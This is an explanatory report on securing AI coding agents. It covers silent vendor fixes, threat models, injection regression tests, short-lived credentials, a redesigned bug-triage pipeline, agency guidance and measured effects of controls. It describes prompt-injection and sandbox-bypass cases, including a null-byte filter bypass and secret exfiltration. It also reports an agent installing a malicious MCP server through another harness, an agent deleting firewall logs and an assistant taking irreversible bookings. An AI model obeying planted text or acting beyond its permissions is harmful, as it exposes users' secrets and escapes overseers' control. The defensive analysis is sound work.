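| Codex branch names (BeyondTrust) | Unknown | By 5 Feb 2026 | 30 Mar 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Accepted as critical |

The table cannot show how long vendors usually take to fix a flaw or how often they reject a report. Security companies chose most of these cases for publication, and a severe flaw or a dispute attracts more attention than a routine fix. Reliable figures would require all the reports that vendors received over a period, including duplicate, rejected and unpublished ones.

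### Silent fixes

A company may pin its coding agent to one version so that every developer and automated job uses the same software. It then updates when it needs a new feature or when its security software reports a flaw. The security software finds flaws by comparing installed versions with public advisories and CVE records. If the vendor fixes a flaw without publishing either, the company gets no warning and keeps using the vulnerable version.

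After a silent fix, a determined attacker can still learn about the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program, while users of older versions may remain unaware of it. Aonan Guan, who discovered Comment and Control, told reporters that without an advisory these users "may never know they are vulnerable", according to VibeCodeHQ.

Guan made the same complaint about Claude Code's sandbox. The Register's *Even Claude agrees* reports his claim that Anthropic had fixed a way around the sandbox twice in five months without a CVE or an advisory for Claude Code. The more recent flaw involved a null byte, a character that some software treats as the end of a name. An attacker could put one in a server's name to make the network filter approve a connection it should have blocked. An injected prompt could then make the agent send out any data accessible from inside the sandbox.

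Vendors can have good reason to delay an advisory, because it can draw attackers' attention to the flaw before users have installed the fix. Automatic updates can shorten this wait. Amazon, for instance, updates the vulnerable part of Amazon Q automatically unless a customer's network prevents it, and it still published a security bulletin for customers who don't receive the update. Cursor's users had a fix for DuneSlide 64 days before the CVE identifiers appeared, but those who stayed on version 2 had no public record of why they should upgrade.

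The decision about scope also affects who hears about a fix. A vendor that decides a report does not describe a flaw has no reason to request a CVE, even if it later changes the behaviour. Anthropic described its symbolic-link warning as security hardening, meaning a general improvement rather than the repair of a flaw. A company using an older version would have had to notice the change itself.

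Pinning can still protect companies from unauthorised releases. The unauthorised release of Cline reached people who installed the newest version, and a company pinned to the previous one would have avoided it. But companies that pin their agents need someone to read both the release notes and the advisories, and vendors need to mention security changes in both.

### Blocking a command or removing the cause

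Anthropic fixed Comment and Control by blocking one command, and responded to Meged's second attack by blocking one route for sending data out. The agent could still read the secrets after both changes, so an attacker only needed to find another command or route.

Such a patch still has some value because developers can write it quickly, it is unlikely to break anyone's work, and it stops attackers who copy the published method. Removing the cause often takes longer and inconveniences users. Google's new trust rule stopped some pipelines from loading their settings, and OpenAI had to divide one job into two.

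A vendor can make the narrow fix first, as long as it keeps the report open afterwards. In the attacks on Claude Code in pipelines, the underlying problem was that commands influenced by a stranger could reach the job's secrets. If those commands ran where they could not reach the secrets, it would matter much less whether the agent used cat, tac or a command that nobody had thought of. The problem with the two lists of read-only commands was simpler to fix. Anthropic could have used one list for both decisions, so that any command allowed to run without approval was also subject to the folder restriction.

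## How can security be built into the development and operation of agents?

Suppose the maintainers test their bug-sorting agent in March and find no way for a planted report to expose a useful credential. In April the model's provider releases a new version. In May a maintainer connects an error tracker, and in June a plugin updates itself. In July someone gives the agent's token permission to change code because another job shares the token and needs that permission. The March test covered none of these changes, and a stranger's error message could now lead to a backdoor in the next release.

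An agent's model, prompts, tools, plugins and permissions can all change separately. If each has an old and a new version, there are 2^5 = 32 possible combinations, and a test before launch covers one. DevOps-integrated security therefore repeats the checks whenever one of these parts changes after launch.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government agencies, uses a hypothetical company to illustrate the problem. The company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool connected to it and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

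### Checks before a change goes live

A threat model lists whose text an agent reads, what the agent can reach, how data can leave, and which control should block each path. Writing one keeps a team from reviewing each new tool in isolation. Each deployment needs its own threat model. In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) started from ten agent risks published by OWASP, a software security non-profit, and judged six of them relevant to a coding agent on one developer's machine. Gore left out insecure communication between agents, for example, because there was only one agent, so a team that adds a second has to put that risk back.

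An agent's permissions and instructions are often stored in ordinary files, where a one-line change can widen its access without anyone noticing. Maintainers can require a second person to approve changes to workflow files, allow lists, MCP settings and instruction files such as AGENTS.md. They should also prevent the agent from making or approving these changes itself.

Code review misses changes made outside the codebase, such as a new tool description on another company's server. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a gateway between agents and their tools that blocks a tool if its description no longer matches the approved version. The design is for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines.

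Regression tests check whether a change has broken something that used to work. To test for prompt injection, maintainers can run two sets of tests after every relevant change, using a copy of the agent's environment with fake credentials. One set sends forbidden tool calls directly to the harness, which should refuse them every time. The other plants injections in each source the agent reads and checks whether a fake credential appears in a reply, a log or an outgoing request.

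The tests with planted text need many runs because the model's behaviour varies. In one of Gore's tests, an agent without a content filter rejected a malicious request before reading the planted text. It had found a security scanner among its skills and then treated the request as a likely attack. It never did this again in similar tests, so that run alone would have been misleading.

If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the team can be 95 percent confident that the true success rate is below

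1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large, so the team needs about 300 failed attempts to rule out a rate above 1 percent. Even then, the result applies only to the texts in the test. The team therefore also needs people to try new attacks from time to time, and should add the successful ones to the test set.

Releasing a change in stages limits the harm from behaviour that nobody thought to test. Gore asked an agent built on the Pi harness to install a malicious MCP server. Pi doesn't support MCP servers, so the agent searched the disk, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. A team could easily leave that path out of its threat model.

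The bug-sorting agent might start by writing its proposed labels to a private log while a maintainer does the sorting. It could then label a tenth of new reports, and later all of them. These stages reveal common failures early, though they do little against an attacker who waits until the agent has its full permissions. Podala Narasimha also gives an agent less freedom for riskier actions. In production, the agent may read data and propose changes without asking, but it needs approval to make a change and may not delete anything.

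### Credentials, logs and recovery

The attacker who published the unauthorised version of Cline used a stolen token that Cline thought it had deleted eight days earlier. A token that expired at the end of each nightly job would have been useless by then. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend such short-lived credentials, limited to the resources and operations that a task needs. The permissions have to be narrow as well because an attacker's script can still use a credential while the job is running.

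When a team discovers a theft, logs help it work out how the theft happened. Each entry should record the event that started the job, the versions of the model, prompt and tools, the tool call and its arguments, and whether the harness or a person allowed it.

The agent must not be able to alter its own log. In another of the agencies' invented examples, an employee asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Logs can also expose secrets or carry planted text to the next agent that reads them, so the harness should remove credentials before it writes an entry and treat the rest as untrusted.

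If an agent is compromised, the team has to stop it quickly. Podala Narasimha proposes a single rehearsed procedure that cancels the agent's credentials, stops its processes, cuts off its network and ends its sessions at the gateway. In a July notice, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also recommended ways to interrupt or halt agents. A rehearsal should end with an attempt to use the old credential. This test would have shown Cline that it had deleted the wrong token.

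The team also has to practise undoing the agent's work. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an incident in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. No attacker was involved, and the assistant could not reverse what it had done. By rehearsing, the team can identify actions it cannot reverse in advance and require approval for them.

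### The bug-report job redesigned

The planted bug report could steal the repository token because one agent read strangers' text, ran commands and had access to the token. The maintainers can divide the work into three jobs, each on a fresh machine with no shared folder or cache:

1. The reading job gives the model the new report and the titles of all open reports. The model has no tools, and the job has no repository credentials. A separate proxy holds the key that pays for the model, accepts only requests to the model and limits spending. The job can connect to nothing else.
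2. The checking job runs ordinary code that accepts or rejects the model's answer.
3. The labelling job has permission to change issues. It runs a fixed script and never receives the report's text.

The model has to answer in a fixed format, such as this:

```
{"kind": "crash", "duplicate_of": 380}
```

The checking job then applies these rules:

```
answer = parse(result, max_bytes=100)
require fields(answer) == {"kind", "duplicate_of"}
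require answer.kind in {"crash", "display", "request", "unclear"}
require answer.duplicate_of is null
        or answer.duplicate_of in open_reports
```

If the answer breaks any rule, the process stops and a maintainer sorts the report. Otherwise the labelling job attaches the label and posts one of four prepared replies. It marks a suspected duplicate as "possible duplicate" but does not close it. GitHub supplies the number of the report to label, so the model cannot choose a different report.

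With 1,000 open reports, the model has 4 × 1,001 = 4,004 possible answers, so a planted report can control about 12 bits of what reaches the labelling job. The attacker cannot fit a command into 12 bits, and the reading job has no secrets to leak.

The separation has to be complete. OpenAI also kept its token away from the run that read strangers' text, but that run shared a folder with the one that had the token. Similarly, Cline's release job shared a cache with the job that read issues. The joint government guidance recommends separate roles for reading and acting, and Podala Narasimha assigns them to two agents. In the bug-report design, the part that acts contains no model, so it cannot follow instructions planted in text.

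An attacker can still get a report mislabelled, such as a serious crash filed as a feature request. They can also interfere with other people's reports, because the model's input includes the titles of all open reports. A planted title might cause it to label every new crash as a duplicate, and maintainers who skip possible duplicates could then miss real bugs. Checking a random sample of labels each week would probably reveal this. An attacker could also file thousands of reports to use up the spending limit.

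Two weaknesses remain outside the model's control. GitHub's permission to change issues covers more than labels, so a bug in the labelling script could do more damage than applying the wrong label. The planted text also stays in the report, where it may later mislead a maintainer's own coding agent.

In exchange, the new system does less useful work for the maintainers. It cannot write a reply about a particular problem or run the software to reproduce a bug. A maintainer could manually start a fourth job to reproduce bugs in a sandbox with no secrets or network access, but many bugs appear only when the software is online.

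### Pinned versions and urgent patches

A team that pins versions must decide how long to wait before it updates. A 24-hour wait would have kept out the unauthorised version of Cline, which was available for about eight hours, as long as someone else discovered the problem first. But when a new version fixes a flaw, the same wait leaves the team exposed to that flaw for another day.

One day is short compared with the 64 days that a team updating only when a CVE appears would have waited for the DuneSlide fix. Vendors sometimes fix flaws silently, so a team also needs to limit how old its pinned versions can get.

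The maintainers could combine these considerations in a release rule. The numbers below are illustrative, and a team should set its own according to what its agent can damage:

- The installed harness, plugins and tool descriptions match the versions that the team approved.
- The team installs ordinary updates no sooner than 24 hours and no later than 14 days after release.
- If an update fixes a published flaw that affects the agent, the team installs it within 24 hours, after running the tests that do not involve the model. The remaining tests follow within two days.
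- The team blocks a release if the harness accepts any forbidden call, if any of 300 injection attempts per source reaches a protected resource, or if the agent completes less than 95 percent of the ordinary tasks it completed before.
- The team has rehearsed revocation within the past 90 days, and the old credential stopped working.

An auditor can answer yes or no to each point from the team's records. If an urgent patch fails the tests, the maintainers turn the agent off and sort reports by hand until they have a version that passes. A provider may change a hosted model without letting customers keep using the old version, so the team should repeat some of the injection tests every day even if it has changed nothing itself.

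The rule will sometimes block a good release. An agent with a true attack success rate of 0.1 percent would fail the test on any given source about a quarter of the time. The team could allow one successful attack in a larger number of attempts, but for an agent that holds release credentials, one successful attack is a good reason to fix the design.

### Official and industry guidance

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. It wrote the guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced models, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) on 3 June.

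| Source | Who has which duties | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Developers design the controls, developers and vendors test them, and vendors and operators deploy and monitor the agent | General advice |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers make models resist injection, deployers restrict and monitor agents, and users decide what access to grant | Preliminary overview |
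| OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, December 2025 | Arranged by risk instead of by who must act | Voluntary |
| NIST, control overlays | Planned for users of one or several agents and for developers | In preparation |

None of these documents is binding by itself, though a customer could make any of them binding by contract. The government agencies describe their guidance as general and disclaim responsibility for losses from using it.

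The government agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and say organisations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access. A release job that reads public bug reports would clearly not meet these recommendations, and neither would many coding agents that run with all of a developer's permissions. The Frontier Model Forum is less strict. It accepts that some skilled users may choose agents for sensitive or high-stakes work, and asks deployers to weigh security against usefulness.

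The forum also gives users considerable responsibility, because the damage an agent can do depends on the permissions they grant. That is reasonable when a product offers clear choices, but a user cannot correct a harness that executes a command before asking for approval. The forum lists tool and harness providers among the responsible parties without giving them a specific duty, although it later calls the harness a natural place for monitoring and enforcement. This gap is serious because so many flaws in coding agents have been in the harness. The government guidance covers it better by making developers and vendors responsible for testing, rollback and vetting outside components.

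Both documents recommend human approval for high-impact actions. The government agencies add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when to require it. The forum warns that approval prompts can create an "illusion of oversight" if people click through them, as most of Anthropic's testers did.

For moderately risky actions, the agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree. This safeguard is weaker if the agents use the same model or read the same planted text, because one injection might work on all of them.

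A team can use OWASP's list of AI agent risks as a checklist when it writes a threat model, though the list is less useful for assigning work. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises the first entries, which include malicious content that changes an agent's goals, misuse of legitimate tools, and leaked or inherited credentials. The full list also covers compromised components, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, misplaced human trust and rogue agents.

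NIST, the US standards institute, has less to offer so far. It is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to AI systems through control overlays. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls with supplementary guidance. Two overlays would cover single agents and multi-agent systems.

According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, last updated in October 2026, the only outline available was for predictive AI. That update renamed the project after an executive order told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST has also requested information about agent security, and Anthropic responded in March 2026, but neither the request nor the response gives companies any controls to apply.

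### What experiments have measured

The government and industry documents recommend many practices but do not measure their effect. Goel did so on a small scale, by repeating the four tests of a minimal GPT-5.1 agent with a simple protection in each. The figures are out of ten runs before and after Goel added the protection:

| Weakness | Protection | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Change in time |
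|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell available for simple file work | Shorter list of allowed tools | 4 → 0 | 7 → 6 | +36 seconds |
| Instructions planted in files | Content filter | 9 → 5 | 10 → 10 | +3,219 seconds |
| Secrets in environment variables | Secrets removed | 10 → 0 | 10 → 10 | +23 seconds |
| Pipeline scripts that leak secrets | Policy check | 10 → 0 | 10 → 10 | −208 seconds |

Removing the secrets worked in every run and added almost no overhead. The filter stopped fewer than half of the unsafe runs and took by far the most time, because the agent kept retrying when it encountered filtered content. The policy check saved time by reducing exploratory tool calls. But zero unsafe runs out of ten is consistent with a true rate of up to about 26 percent, and Goel did not adapt the attacks to the protections.

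Gore tested four ready-made controls on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, both set to allow every action. Each of the 23 tests earned one point for a pass and half a point for a partial failure. The scores, in percent, were as follows:

| Tests | Claude Code, before → after | Codex, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Content filter | 66.7 → 66.7 | 61.1 → 61.1 |
| Skill scanner | 58.3 → 100 | 16.7 → 75.0 |
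| Tool restrictions | 50.0 → 100 | 50.0 → 50.0 |
| Sandbox | 58.3 → 100 | 50.0 → 83.3 |
| All | 60.9 → 87.0 | 45.7 → 69.6 |

Gore then built the last three controls into a Pi-based harness that developers can install with one command. The harness scored 100 percent in those three categories. This suggests that a security team can give many developers the same protections without having each one configure an agent.

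Gore designed the tests to show whether each control works at all, not whether it withstands a skilled attacker, so a score of 100 percent does not mean that the harness is secure. The scores imply that only two tests concerned tool restrictions. Those restrictions blocked two commands for deleting files, but an agent could still delete the files another way.

The controls also interfered with each other. The content filter treated the skill scanner as a prompt injection and blocked it, so Gore had to turn the filter off except in the filter's own tests. The sandbox's network filter would not run alongside Codex's own network proxy. On Claude Code, the network filter blocked the connection to the model until Gore also allowed a monitoring company's addresses. Each allowed address is another possible way for data to leave. A team therefore has to test the effects of adding a new security tool.

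Podala Narasimha's Kubernetes design has seven layers of controls, including separate identities, sandboxes, network limits and the gateway. The paper explains how the layers should stop four attacks but leaves the experiments to future work. In one example, an attacker plants an instruction in a log entry to make the agent shut down a shop's checkout service by reducing its running copies to zero. Both the gateway and Kubernetes itself have rules against this.

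Two layers protect against a failure in either one, but not against a mistake they share. Both sample rules forbid only zero copies, so a request to reduce a busy service from 50 copies to one would pass both, and stopping it would depend on a person rejecting it at the approval step. Podala Narasimha presents the policies as illustrations and acknowledges that approval fatigue, misleading summaries and inconsistent policies would remain problems. It would take an experiment to find out how often these problems defeat the design in practice.

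### Costs and too many alerts

A small project can remove unneeded credentials and require review of instruction files in an afternoon. Injection tests are more expensive. If one run costs ten cents, 300 attempts on each of four sources cost $120 for every change, and someone has to keep the attacks up to date. In Gore's tests, scanning a skill took about two to eight minutes, compared with at most 30 seconds without the scanner.

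Narrow permissions also make agents less convenient. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of an agent that updates a calendar every day from the user's inbox. If its access expires after each task, the user has to grant it again every morning or let another program do so automatically.

Monitoring can take the most attention. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls a day and faces one real attack a week, and a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless calls. The team receives about 700 false alerts for each real one, even if the detector never misses an attack. People who have to read all these alerts will probably start dismissing them, much as users do with approval prompts.

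The joint government guidance recommends monitoring prompts, tool calls, memory, internal reasoning and decisions, but acknowledges that long, repetitive logs make it hard to find what matters. A team can keep broad logs for later investigation but alert a person only to a few events that should never happen, such as a forbidden tool call or any use of a fake credential. For the redesigned bug-report job, one such event would be the reading job connecting to anything except the model's proxy. The network can block that connection even if nobody reads the alert.
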